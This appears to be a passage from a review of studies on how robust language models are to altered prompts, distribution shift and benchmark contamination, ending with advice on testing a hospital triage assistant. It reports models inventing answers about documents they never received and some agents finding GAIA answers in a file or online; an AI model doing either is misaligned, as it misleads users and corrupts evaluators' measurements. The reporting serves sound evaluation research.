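Some hospitals may prefer models that run on their own computers, to keep patient data on site. *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* (Harada, 2026) tested three such models: DeepSeek-R1 14B, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss 20B. The test used six invented patients who got worse over three stages, such as one whose pneumonia progressed towards sepsis. At each stage, each model assigned probabilities to ten possible diagnoses and eight actions, including antibiotics and transfer to intensive care.

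Harada compared a neutral prompt with 20 variants that changed the politeness, urgency, tone or intended reader but kept the medical facts the same. At the last stage, the model's preferred action differed from its choice under the neutral prompt in 25% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the model and its general instructions. Probabilities for actions shifted more than probabilities for diagnoses in all nine combinations of model and instructions. Overall, the differences were larger at the last stage than at the first. The models could see their earlier replies, so an early difference may have carried forward.

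An instruction designed to keep answers stable reduced the shifts by 27% for Gemma but hardly helped the other two models. With this instruction, 40% of gpt-oss's replies were unusable by the last stage, compared with 27% under the basic instructions. Gemma's replies were always in the right format, but at the last stage its stated first choice was the action it had given the highest probability only about 39% of the time.

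Harada warns against reading these switching rates as error rates. A model that switches from oxygen to antibiotics for a patient who needs both has not necessarily made a mistake. Some of the prompt variants could also justify a different action. One that stresses the danger of missing a severe illness, for example, might lead a doctor to choose intensive care sooner. The study ran every prompt three times but does not report how often answers changed between repeats of the same prompt, so part of the 25% to 58% may be random variation.

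### Mental health support

*TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six general models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and six trained for medicine or mental health. Their two tasks were to identify a mental disorder from a piece of text and to write a supportive reply to someone in distress. The study altered letters, words or whole sentences in the inputs, at three levels of intensity.

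Every model became less accurate at identifying disorders as the changes grew heavier. Simpsybot, a mental health model, did worst, falling from 50% to 21%. Scores for the written replies fell most for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 4.59 to 1.92 on a five-point scale, and generally fell less for the specialised models.

Claude's result is surprising because it scored so well on clean messages. Claude may have asked what garbled messages meant, and GPT-4.1, which graded the replies, may have marked this down as unhelpful or cold. Reading a sample of the low-scoring replies would help check this. Until someone does, the result is weak evidence that Claude gives worse support to people who type badly.

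### Why the medical results seem to conflict

Joshi describes language models as notably robust, while Zhao and Yang warn of a serious risk. Much of this disagreement comes from how they summarise their results. Joshi counts a model as stable if it loses less than 5% of its original score. By that definition, all four of Zhao and Yang's models were stable under everyday wording, but only Llama was stable under false claims. That makes five stable results out of eight, or 63%, slightly better than the 56% Joshi reports.

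The mix of stressors also affects such a percentage. Without the word-deletion tests, Joshi's share of stable or better results would rise from 40 of 72 (56%) to 32 of 48 (67%). Adding mild or severe stressors can therefore make the same models look more or less robust, and an overall percentage means little without the results for each stressor.

Harada's much larger figures include every change of preferred action, even when the new action is no worse, so they are closer to a flip rate than to a loss of accuracy. Xiong and colleagues report ratings of written replies, and a rating can fall because of tone as well as content.

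The tasks also differ. Damaged abstracts were probably easier to sort because the models had only three categories to choose from. The options for the next treatment are closer in merit, so a small shift in emphasis may change which one a model recommends. Across the four studies, the models seem to have handled light surface damage fairly well when they had to choose a label, and to have been less steady when they had to weigh a false claim, recommend an action or write a reply. Nobody has yet tested this by giving the same models all of these tasks under the same stressors.

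### Legal questions

American judges often interpret a contract or law by asking what its words would mean to an ordinary speaker of English. In a dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models what the word ordinarily means and discussed their answers in his opinion. He reasoned that models are trained on so much everyday writing that they can help predict how people use a word.

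*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea on 138 invented insurance disputes. In one, a minor accident damages the satellite navigation device in Steve's car, and the policy covers "accessories". The study asked 14 open-weight models and GPT-4 about each dispute in nine ways. Some versions changed only the order of the choices, such as "yes or no" and "no or yes". Others asked whether the customer was *not* covered, or whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement about coverage. A consistent model would reach the same conclusion about whether the customer was covered every time, even when that meant changing its answer from yes to no.

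The models often reached very different conclusions when only the form of the question changed. Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models' answers with those of 1,338 American English speakers who had judged the same disputes. The agreement was moderate at best and depended on the form of the question. A lawyer could exploit this by trying several forms and showing the court only the one that favoured the client.

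Ordinary meaning has no answer key, so this study measures consistency and agreement with people and cannot measure a drop in accuracy. Some of the nine forms are also harder than others. For example, many people would have to think twice about whether they disagree that John is not covered. Reversing the order of "yes" and "no" is a cleaner test because it makes the question no harder for people. The researchers took each model's answer from the probabilities of its first word, so the results may not hold for newer models that reason at length before answering.

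People without a lawyer are likely to include details that have no legal importance. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) imitated this by placing multiple-choice legal questions between blocks of scenic description. This filler contained no numbers or legal terms, so it was about as easy to ignore as irrelevant text can be. The paper reports that the OpenAI models in its small sample differed in robustness, and that the same change sometimes moved their results in opposite directions.

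Real clients add details that sound as if they might matter. *OpenExempt* (2026), a benchmark about which assets a debtor can protect, comes closer to this by including distractions such as property the debtor does not own and trips that do not change where the debtor legally lives. A separate set of questions adds people's opinions, which have no legal force, about which assets are protected. Each set has a matching version without the distractions, so testers can measure how much each kind lowers a model's performance.

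These studies give good reason to doubt a model's legal conclusion when it is based on a single wording of the prompt. There are too few studies, and the models they tested are too old or too similar, to estimate how often current models fail on legal questions.

### Company reports and financial exams

*Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the financial studies, tested 24 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 220 questions and writing tasks about American companies' annual reports, most of them longer than 16,000 tokens. Each question also had a misspelled version, a version shortened like a search query, and a version in everyday words, such as "Why did the company make more money in 2017?" Another test kept the original question but added errors to the report like those from a poor scan.

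The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers from the five commercial models. For the last column, a model had to answer all five versions acceptably.

| Model | Original | Misspelled | Shortened | Everyday words | Poor scan | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 98 | 96 | 96 | 95 | 90 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94 | 94 | 92 | 95 | 85 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96 | 96 | 94 | 92 | 92 | 84 |
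| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95 | 95 | 95 | 88 | 91 | 83 |
| o1 | 97 | 95 | 94 | 89 | 94 | 81 |

Misspellings lowered these models' scores by at most two points, while everyday wording lowered them by three to eight. Zhao and Yang found only a small loss from everyday wording in medicine, but they replaced individual medical terms, while Kamble and colleagues had a model rewrite the whole question, which could have made it vaguer. With any single change, o1 still gave acceptable answers to at least 89% of the questions, but it gave acceptable answers to all five versions of only 81% of them.

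Kamble and colleagues then removed the report or replaced it with an irrelevant one. A good reply would explain the problem and decline to answer. All 24 models were worse at this kind of reply than at answering, and most did worse when the report was missing than when it was irrelevant. The most robust model, o3-mini, made up information in 41% of these cases. Someone whose upload had failed could get a confident answer about a report the model never received. Palmyra-Fin, which is made by the researchers' employer, Writer, was the best at declining and did so acceptably 80% of the time. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, graded all the answers.

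*RealFin* (2026) removed necessary information from English and Chinese questions of the kind used in professional finance exams, and found that general models tended to guess instead of noticing that it was missing. General models had almost all the best scores on the original questions, but models specialised in finance had about a fifth of the best scores once information was missing. The specialised models also had serious weaknesses, including scores of zero on some topics.

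A financial question can also look complete and still have two correct answers. *FinInteract* (2026) gives the example of a user asking for Meta Platforms' operating income. In 2023 it was $46.75 billion for the whole company, but $62.87 billion for the division that includes Facebook and Instagram. Both figures are in the official filings. A tester who accepts only one figure would mark a model wrong for giving the other, even though the user didn't specify which they wanted. Accepting both would miss that the user may have been misled. The model would do best to ask which figure the user wants, or give both with labels.

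The financial evidence therefore suggests that missing or ambiguous information is more dangerous than bad spelling. Most of the supporting numbers come from one study, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

### Business software

Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, tested 11 models on four tasks that companies use them for: summarising a support case, summarising a support chat, answering a question from reference documents and extracting details into a form. The researchers, who work for the software company ServiceNow, used GPT-4.1 to write 420 realistic IT problems, such as a security system that blocks file sharing, and made all four tasks from each problem.

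Their abstract reports losses of up to 40 percentage points, but these are not points of accuracy. The score works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 compares the replies to the original and altered prompts, and decides whether the content differs.
2. If it does, both replies get quality ratings, for example for completeness and for keeping to the facts. A scoring program compares the extracted form entries instead.
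3. The reply counts against the model if any quality rating has changed, even for the better.

score = 1 − (share of replies with different content × share of those with different quality)

If 50 of 100 replies differ in content and 15 of those 50 also differ in quality, the score is 85%. Some of those 15 may be improvements, so the score is closer to a flip rate than to a measure of lost quality. Bogavelli and colleagues also sent each model the same prompt twice as a control.

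| What changed | Average score | Points below the repeated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt twice) | 94.3 | – |
| Spelling, punctuation, spacing, capitals, tone or phrasing | 85.5 | 8.8 |
| Required output format, such as JSON or XML | 84.0 | 10.3 |
| Different languages for the documents and the reply | 82.1 | 12.3 |
| The whole task in another language | 79.2 | 15.1 |
| Order of the parts of the prompt | 76.3 | 18.0 |

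The loss of about 40 points comes from a single comparison, in which Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.8 when the prompt was repeated and 53.4 when the documents and the reply were in different languages. GPT-5.2, the best model overall, lost less than three points under the same change. A switch of language is hardly a minor change, and a company whose customers and staff all use English can ignore this result. Almost every company will encounter spelling and similar changes, which lowered Llama's score by 16.7 points and GPT-5.2's by 2.6.

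The type of model mattered more than its size. Ministral 3 8B scored 89.4 overall, nearly 20 points more than Llama 3.1 8B, although both have about 8 billion parameters. It also scored 2.1 points more than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, but that model's scores varied so much between runs that the gap may be due to chance.

An average can hide a failure that would make a model useless for a particular job. Ministral scored 92.0 when replying in JSON but 58.0 in YAML, another format that programs read. Gemma 3 12B never produced valid XML. A company that feeds a model's replies into other software should test the model in the exact format that software needs.

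The paper lists several limits. Nearly all the problems concern IT, each test applies one change at a time, nobody checked the machine translations of the documents, and the reasoning models ran at the lowest setting. A further weakness is that GPT-4.1, which finished second among the models tested, also wrote the problems and graded most of the replies.

### Agents that use tools

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it takes actions, and in customer service it may cancel the wrong booking or refund the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and tau-bench. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require web searches, files and several steps. In tau-bench, the agent helps a simulated airline customer change or cancel a flight. The researchers used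 only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

They tested each agent in four ways:

- Five runs of every unchanged task, with randomness set to zero where the model allowed it.
- Five rewordings of each task by GPT-4o in the style of a hurried user, such as "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"
- Tool faults, such as timeouts and server errors, with a 20% chance of a fault at each call.
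- Changes to the tools' data, such as different date formats and field names.

On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents kept an average of 97% of their original accuracy with tool faults, 95% with changed data and 86% when requests were reworded. Rewording lowered accuracy more than tool faults did for all 15. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a broken tool seems more serious than a casually worded request.

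This may be partly because the faults were mild. According to the published pseudocode, the test software retries each failed call up to three times before it gives the agent an error. The retries have a 70%, 50% and 30% chance of failing, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time. With an initial fault rate of 20%, the agent therefore has to handle errors on only about 2% of calls. A tool that stayed broken for an hour would be a much harder test and could change the ranking of faults and rewording.

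The rewordings hurt performance most on GAIA, while most of the leading models were robust to them on tau-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading seldom matters. On GAIA, a slight misreading can start the agent on a different web search and lead it further and further from the right answer. GAIA also requires an exact answer, so a rewording that dropped a detail about the answer's format could turn a correct result into a failure. GPT-4o was instructed to keep every detail in the rewordings, but the paper describes no human check of them.

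#### Slow growth in reliability

The study's overall reliability score averages consistency between runs, robustness, and how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of new models, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than the models they replaced. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87.

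Some of this contrast comes from the scoring. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its consistency on that task is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Five failures also score 1, so the agent with 16.7% accuracy gets 0.80 for consistency, almost as much as the 0.85 of the agent with 80.0% accuracy. Many weak agents also had robustness scores close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separate reliability from ability, which is reasonable for measuring how erratic an agent is. However, this means the reliability score can grow slowly even when the number of failed tasks falls sharply.

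The type of failure also matters to customers. The most common violation on tau-bench was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and GPT-4o rated most violations as low or moderate in severity.

According to the study, its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. Each benchmark was run with only one agent program (the software that connects the model to its tools), and another program could give different results. Setting randomness to zero may also make the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The final version corrects an early formula that gave a consistency score of zero to any task with mixed results. It also corrects a problem that had let some agents find GAIA's answers in a file or online.

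### The main results side by side

| Domain and study | Stressor | Result | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health text, Joshi | Deleted words | Loss of 5% or more in 16 of 24 combinations | GPT, Llama and BlueBERT |
| Public health, Zhao and Yang | False claims | 7.2 points of accuracy | Four small models |
| Public health, Zhao and Yang | Everyday wording | 1.4 points of accuracy | The same four |
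| Emergency care, Harada | Tone, urgency and similar changes | Preferred action changed in 25% to 58% of comparisons | Three local models |
| Mental health, Xiong and colleagues | Altered letters, words or sentences | Reply rating fell from 4.59 to 1.92 out of 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, the worst of 12 |
| Law, Purushothama and colleagues | Form of the question | Conclusions changed, with no answer key to measure a loss | 14 open-weight models and GPT-4 |
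| Finance, Kamble and colleagues | Everyday words | 3 to 8 points of acceptable answers | Five commercial models out of 24 |
| Business software, Bogavelli and colleagues | Spelling, tone and similar changes | 8.8 points on a score that counts any change in quality | 11 models |
| Agents, Rabanser and colleagues | Rewording | 14% of original accuracy | 15 models |
| Agents, Rabanser and colleagues | Tool faults | 3% of original accuracy | The same 15 |

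Rows from different studies cannot be compared. The only rows from the same study that can be compared are the two public-health rows and, for the mild faults in that test, the two agent rows. The emergency-care and business-software figures include changes that did no harm, and the mental-health figure is for the worst model, not an average. The agent figures are shares of the original accuracy, not percentage points.

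## When real use differs from the test data

Most of the studies so far altered the questions in a fixed test. In real use, a model also receives new questions, the mix of questions differs from the test, and the right answers sometimes differ too. All of these changes are distribution shifts, and simple probability notation helps to tell them apart.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. Let X be a message and Y its correct label, so that P(X, Y) is the probability that a randomly chosen message is X and has the label Y. Zhang and colleagues use this notation for a difference between training and test data. The hospital needs to compare the test data with the messages it actually gets:

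P_test(X, Y) ≠ P_use(X, Y)

The same probability equals P(X) × P(Y given X), and also P(Y) × P(X given Y). Each form of shift changes a different part.

| What changes | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | P(X) changes, P(Y given X) does not | A second hospital joins, where patients are older and describe the same symptoms in other words |
| The frequency of each answer | P(Y) changes, P(X given Y) does not | In an epidemic, the share of urgent messages rises from 5% to 20% |
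| The correct answer for the same input | P(Y given X) changes | A new guideline makes a symptom urgent that used to be routine |

Accuracy can hide the last two. Suppose the model labels 90% of urgent messages and 90% of routine ones correctly, and the hospital gets 1,000 messages a day. The model misses 5 urgent messages a day before the epidemic and 20 a day during it, but its accuracy stays at 90%. Now suppose the new guideline changes 4% of messages from routine to urgent. The model still labels most of them routine, so its true accuracy falls to 86.8%. Its score on the old test stays at 90%, because the answer key also predates the guideline.

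Real shifts are rarely this simple. An epidemic brings new symptoms as well as more urgent cases, and it makes an ambiguous message more likely to be urgent. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), which is about monitoring a clinical triage tool, lists several kinds of shift: new protocols, new devices, a changing patient population and changes in how common a disease is. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) adds evolving guidelines.

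Outsiders seldom know what a language model was trained on, which makes it harder to tell whether real use differs from the training data. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) treats all clinical data as outside the training distribution and argues that older ideas about drift do not carry over directly. A hospital can still compare its own messages with those in the test data.

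### Why edited test questions are no substitute

Adding typing errors to old messages changes their text but not the patients, the symptoms, the share of urgent cases or the answer key. The test therefore doesn't measure how well a model would handle an epidemic or a new guideline, and it gives only a little information about its performance at a new hospital.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe three types of stress test:

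- A contrastive test edits an input and compares the result with the original. Most of the tests in earlier sections are of this type.
- A stratified test compares results between groups within the same data, such as younger and older patients.
- A shifted test measures performance on data from a different distribution, which a tester can create by editing the old data or by collecting new data.

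Only some shifts require new data. If urgent messages look the same during an epidemic as before it, the hospital can estimate the epidemic's effect by reweighting its existing results, as in the calculation above. If a guideline changes, clinicians can relabel the old messages. Testing for a new hospital requires a sample of that hospital's messages.

### Underspecification

Two models with the same test score can behave very differently when the data shifts. D'Amour and colleagues trace this to underspecification, which means that a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but have learned different things.

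Suppose patients with urgent problems at the first hospital usually ask for a call back. One model relies on symptoms, another relies partly on the request for a call, and both score 90%. The second hospital instructs everyone on its web form to ask for a call. The model that relies partly on these requests now marks far too many messages as urgent, and no test on the first hospital's messages could have revealed this problem.

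Underspecification differs from the better-known problem of a shortcut that improves the test score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer system that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so any model trained to score as well as possible on those pictures would have used them. Under underspecification, a sound model with an equally good score exists, but nothing in the training procedure favors it. Even the random seed, a number that sets the starting point of training, can determine which model results. D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Stress-test results differed from model to model, whereas a shortcut that improved the test score would have lowered them all by a similar amount.

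In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models to find tumours in slides of breast tissue. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from hospitals in the training data, accuracy on slides from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The random seed can't be the whole explanation, since the models differed in design and the spread remained after averaging ten training runs of each.

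The evidence for large language models is weaker. In Zhao and Yang's tweet test, Llama and Qwen began with equal scores and ended with very different ones, but the two models come from different companies and learned from different text, so they did not come from the same training procedure. A proper test would require training the same large model several times, which is extremely expensive. Whatever the cause, equal scores on a public benchmark are a poor reason for a buyer to treat two models as interchangeable.

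### Effective robustness

In most of the comparisons in Miller's study, accuracy on ordinary test data predicted accuracy on shifted data almost perfectly, but the tissue slides were an exception. The study covered more than 3,000 trained models and several kinds of shift, including new photographs collected by the original method, satellite images from later years and wildlife camera images from new locations. The satellite, wildlife and tissue data come from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of shifts that arise in practice.

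The results for most shifts fell close to a straight line once the scale was stretched near 0% and 100%. For one re-created set of photographs, the line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. Most models still lost accuracy on the new data, but by a predictable amount.

Effective robustness is whatever remains after this prediction:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy that the trend predicts from ordinary accuracy

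Suppose models that score 90% on the first hospital's messages usually score 80% on the second's, and models that score 95% usually score 88%. A model that drops from 90% to 86% has an effective robustness of 6 points, since the usual score is 80%. A model that drops from 95% to 88% has none, but it is the better choice for the second hospital because it makes fewer mistakes there. The measure is therefore less useful to buyers than to researchers, who want to know whether a training method adds something beyond general ability.

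Some artificial changes also did not follow the pattern. Models' accuracy was much harder to predict on pictures with added random noise than on re-created test sets, which is another reason not to rely on edited inputs alone.

Results for language models are less regular. Miller and colleagues mention earlier work that found a near-perfect line for a re-created version of SQuAD, which tests whether models can find answers in Wikipedia passages. Kumar and Mishra report that later studies with BOSS, a set of language tests for distribution shift, found straight lines, bent lines and V shapes, depending on the task, the size of the model and the length of training. In a V shape, accuracy on shifted data falls as ordinary accuracy rises over part of the range. Nobody appears to have published these trend lines for the leading models of 2026, and contamination would make them hard to interpret.

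### Contamination

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer without working it out, and may fail on a new version of the same question.

Memorised answers can make a model seem either less or more robust than it is. Suppose a model can really solve 70% of the questions and has memorised the answers to a random 40%. Its baseline accuracy is 82% (40% from memory, plus 70% of the other 60%). If rewording the questions stops the model from recalling the answers but does no other harm, its score falls 12 points to 70%, even though its ability to solve the questions hasn't changed. Typing errors might not affect recall. If they lower the model's real ability from 70% to 60%, its score falls by only 6 points, because it still gets the memorised questions right.

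#### GSM-Symbolic and MATH-Perturb

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 school arithmetic problems and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was more than one standard deviation above the average score on the new versions. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation, and argued more broadly that language models do not reason logically. GPT-4o's drop was negligible, but *MathRobust-LV* (2025) found that every model tested scored lower on new versions of problems than on the originals.

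The result now looks weaker than its reputation suggests. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open-weight models and allowed for the fact that 50 versions of one problem are not independent. Only eight models' scores changed significantly. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained four of those eight changes. A test built on 100 problems could have missed smaller real drops, but the study leaves little support for a sweeping claim about reasoning.

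*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used harder material, 279 competition problems that twelve mathematically trained PhD students rewrote in two ways. The simple variant needs the same method as the original, while the hard variant looks almost the same but needs a different, more difficult method. The table shows accuracy for five of the 18 models tested.

| Model | Original (%) | Simple variants (%) | Hard variants (%) |
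|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The two strongest models did almost as well on the simple variants as on the original problems, so they had not just memorised answers. The large drops on the hard variants are difficult to interpret, because those problems would be harder for anyone. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 of the errors by hand and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's to memorised methods. In one problem, three of ten people at a round table give a presentation, and the original task is to find the probability that these three sit side by side (1 in 12). In the variant, they must also present in the order they sit, which makes the answer 1 in 36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes still answered 1 in 12.

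The results of MetaMath-13B, an older mathematics model, show the effect of memorised answers. It solved 32% of the original problems from the public training set and 5% of those from the test set. On the simple variants it solved 7% and 8% respectively, so it no longer did better on the training-set problems.

#### Contamination in 2026

Some current models were trained on the tasks used to test them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects, and for a time most developers used it to compare models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit in which GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized details of the tasks. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact text of the task for some tasks, and Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID number.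 The audit shows that the models had been exposed to the tasks, but it does not measure how much this raised their scores.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reruns MaxxBench on newer, mostly Chinese models. MaxxBench slightly changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 known programming tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 75.8% to 62.5%. The study does not compare the difficulty of the two sets, so part of the drop may come from altered tasks being harder.

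Kimi K3.1 Pro also stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests of another benchmark, on 9 of 63 tasks compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. A model might guess some of these rules, such as the usual ranges of the four voices in a Bach chorale, which any harmony textbook gives. But guessing does not so easily explain an experiment the paper also cites, in which the model kept following a remembered rule after testers had changed the task to contradict it.

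The strongest evidence comes from four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Given one test question, some wrote out other questions from the same test, word for word and with the answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from Baidu, reproduced 96% of the programming test HumanEval, 80% of GSM8K (the source of the problems in *GSM-Symbolic*) and 35% of GPQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%, 1% and 0%. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place among the four to last. The adjusted score underestimates ERNIE's ability, because the model could surely have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. But anyone who measures robustness with HumanEval or GSM8K should first check whether the model can reproduce the questions from memory.

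Results on new questions are more reassuring. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, which takes new questions from recent research papers, usually every month, and retires them after three months. Models' results are "almost always very consistent" between editions that came out before their own release and later ones, whereas memorisation would have raised their scores on the earlier editions. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 80.6% on the current questions, while the best model of a year earlier scored a little under 20%. Memorisation therefore cannot explain most of the recent progress in mathematics, although it makes some scores on older public benchmarks worthless.

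### Languages and dialects

A new group of users may write in another language or dialect. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) changed the language of the prompt in two narrow tasks. Accuracy fell from 98% to 83% in one and from 90% to 86% in the other. In the first task, rephrasing the prompt lowered accuracy more than changing its language did, to 71%. In the business software study, switching the whole task to another language also lowered scores, and by more than changes to spelling, tone and the like.

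Both studies translated existing tasks. Patients who write in another language may also have different illnesses and describe them in other ways, which a translated test doesn't capture.

Neither study tested shifts in dialect, which are easier to overlook because the text looks familiar. "I was sick last night" usually means "I vomited" in Britain and "I was ill" in the United States. If a model sorts patients' messages, the correct label for that sentence could therefore depend on the writer's dialect. A tester would need messages from real speakers, labelled by people who know the dialect.

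### Changes over time and after an update

A test result can become outdated even if the model doesn't change, because patients bring new complaints, new medicines come onto the market and guidelines change. The model keeps the knowledge it had at the end of its training. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework* cites studies in which more than 90% of AI models could get worse over time. That figure covers AI models in general, and there is no comparable figure for language models in use. Published before-and-after measurements of deployed language models are rare, so little is known about how fast their performance declines.

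A model's performance can also change when the provider updates it, even if the messages it receives stay the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes studies in which GPT-4 became worse over time at following instructions and answering radiology questions. GPT-4 is long out of date, but providers still change models already in use. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 warns that results from live models may differ from those at launch.

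An update that improves a model's average accuracy can still introduce new errors. Suppose an update raises the message sorter's accuracy from 90% to 92%. For every 1,000 messages, it might correct 50 old errors and introduce 30 new ones, which nurses who had learned where the old version went wrong would not expect. The hospital can find the new errors by running the same test before and after the update and counting them separately from the corrected ones. Some providers let customers stay on a fixed version, which avoids such surprises until the provider withdraws it. A fixed version can still make new errors when illnesses or guidelines change, so the hospital still has to monitor it and test it on recent messages.

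## How to design a robustness test for a high-stakes use

A robustness test for a high-stakes use should start with the use and its dangers, then turn to stressors. Many published studies start instead with changes that a program can easily generate, such as random typing errors, and measure how much a model's performance drops. A hospital that uses an assistant to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine needs to know specifically how often the assistant will put an urgent message in the routine queue, and which conditions make that more likely.

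### Define the use and list the failures

A useful claim has to specify what it covers, because "no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions" (National Research Council, *Software for Dependable Systems*, 2007). The hospital might limit its claim to English messages that adult patients send through its web form, provided that nurses read the urgent queue within 30 minutes and the routine queue within two days. The assistant should pass any other message, such as one about a child, to a nurse without labeling it.

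Tests outside those limits can still be informative. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft international standard on statistical methods, gives the example of a speech recogniser designed for German as spoken in Germany. Testing it on Austrian German shows Austrian users what to expect without committing the developer to support them.

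The hospital then lists the failures that matter and how serious each one is.

| Failure | Likely consequence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| An urgent message gets a routine label | A patient with chest pain may wait two days | Critical |
| The software fails and a message reaches neither queue | Nobody reads it | Critical |
| The assistant labels a message outside its intended use | The label may be wrong in ways nobody has tested | Serious |
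| A routine message gets an urgent label | A nurse reads it sooner than necessary | Minor alone, serious in large numbers |

Overall accuracy would hide these differences. Suppose, as before, that 50 of the hospital's 1,000 daily messages are urgent and the assistant labels 90% of each kind correctly. It then misses 5 urgent messages a day and raises 95 false alarms, so the overall figure depends almost entirely on the less serious mistake. False alarms still matter, because they would make up about two thirds of the urgent queue and slow the nurses down. The hospital should therefore measure missed urgent messages and false alarms separately.

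### Choose stressors and grade them

The ISO/IEC draft describes two ways to find stressors, working down from a hazard and working up from records, and the hospital needs both. For the first, a clinician asks how a message about a heart attack could end up in the routine queue. The patient might misspell the symptom, mention it after a long paragraph about a prescription, or insist that it's only heartburn. For the second, a tester reads a random sample of past messages, along with complaints and incident reports, and counts what patients actually do.

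Records show how common a stressor is, but a sample can easily miss a rare one. If one message in 1,000 has a particular feature, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no example. Rare stressors can also do as much damage as common ones. Suppose 30% of urgent messages contain typing errors, which raise the miss rate for those messages by 2 percentage points, and 3% bury the symptom, which raises it by 20 points. Each stressor then adds 0.6 points to the overall miss rate.

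Real messages are also the best guide to how strong each stressor should be. The mild level could match a typical message, the moderate level the worst 5% of messages, and the severe level the worst message found in the records.

| Stressor | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | One word in 50 | One word in 20 | One word in five, including the symptom |
| Buried symptom | In the second sentence | After a paragraph about a prescription | In the last line of a 400-word message |
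| Patient's own explanation | "Not sure what this is" | "Maybe I pulled a muscle" | "It's definitely just heartburn" |

Testers should also combine stressors, since pairs did far more damage than single stressors in Romanou's small experiment. The ISO/IEC draft requires testing each stressor separately where possible, as well as testing "meaningful combinations". Eight stressors at three levels give 24 single tests but 252 pairs, so the hospital has to choose. It could reasonably test the pairs that occur most often in its records, plus any that clinicians consider especially dangerous.

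### Have clinicians check the altered messages

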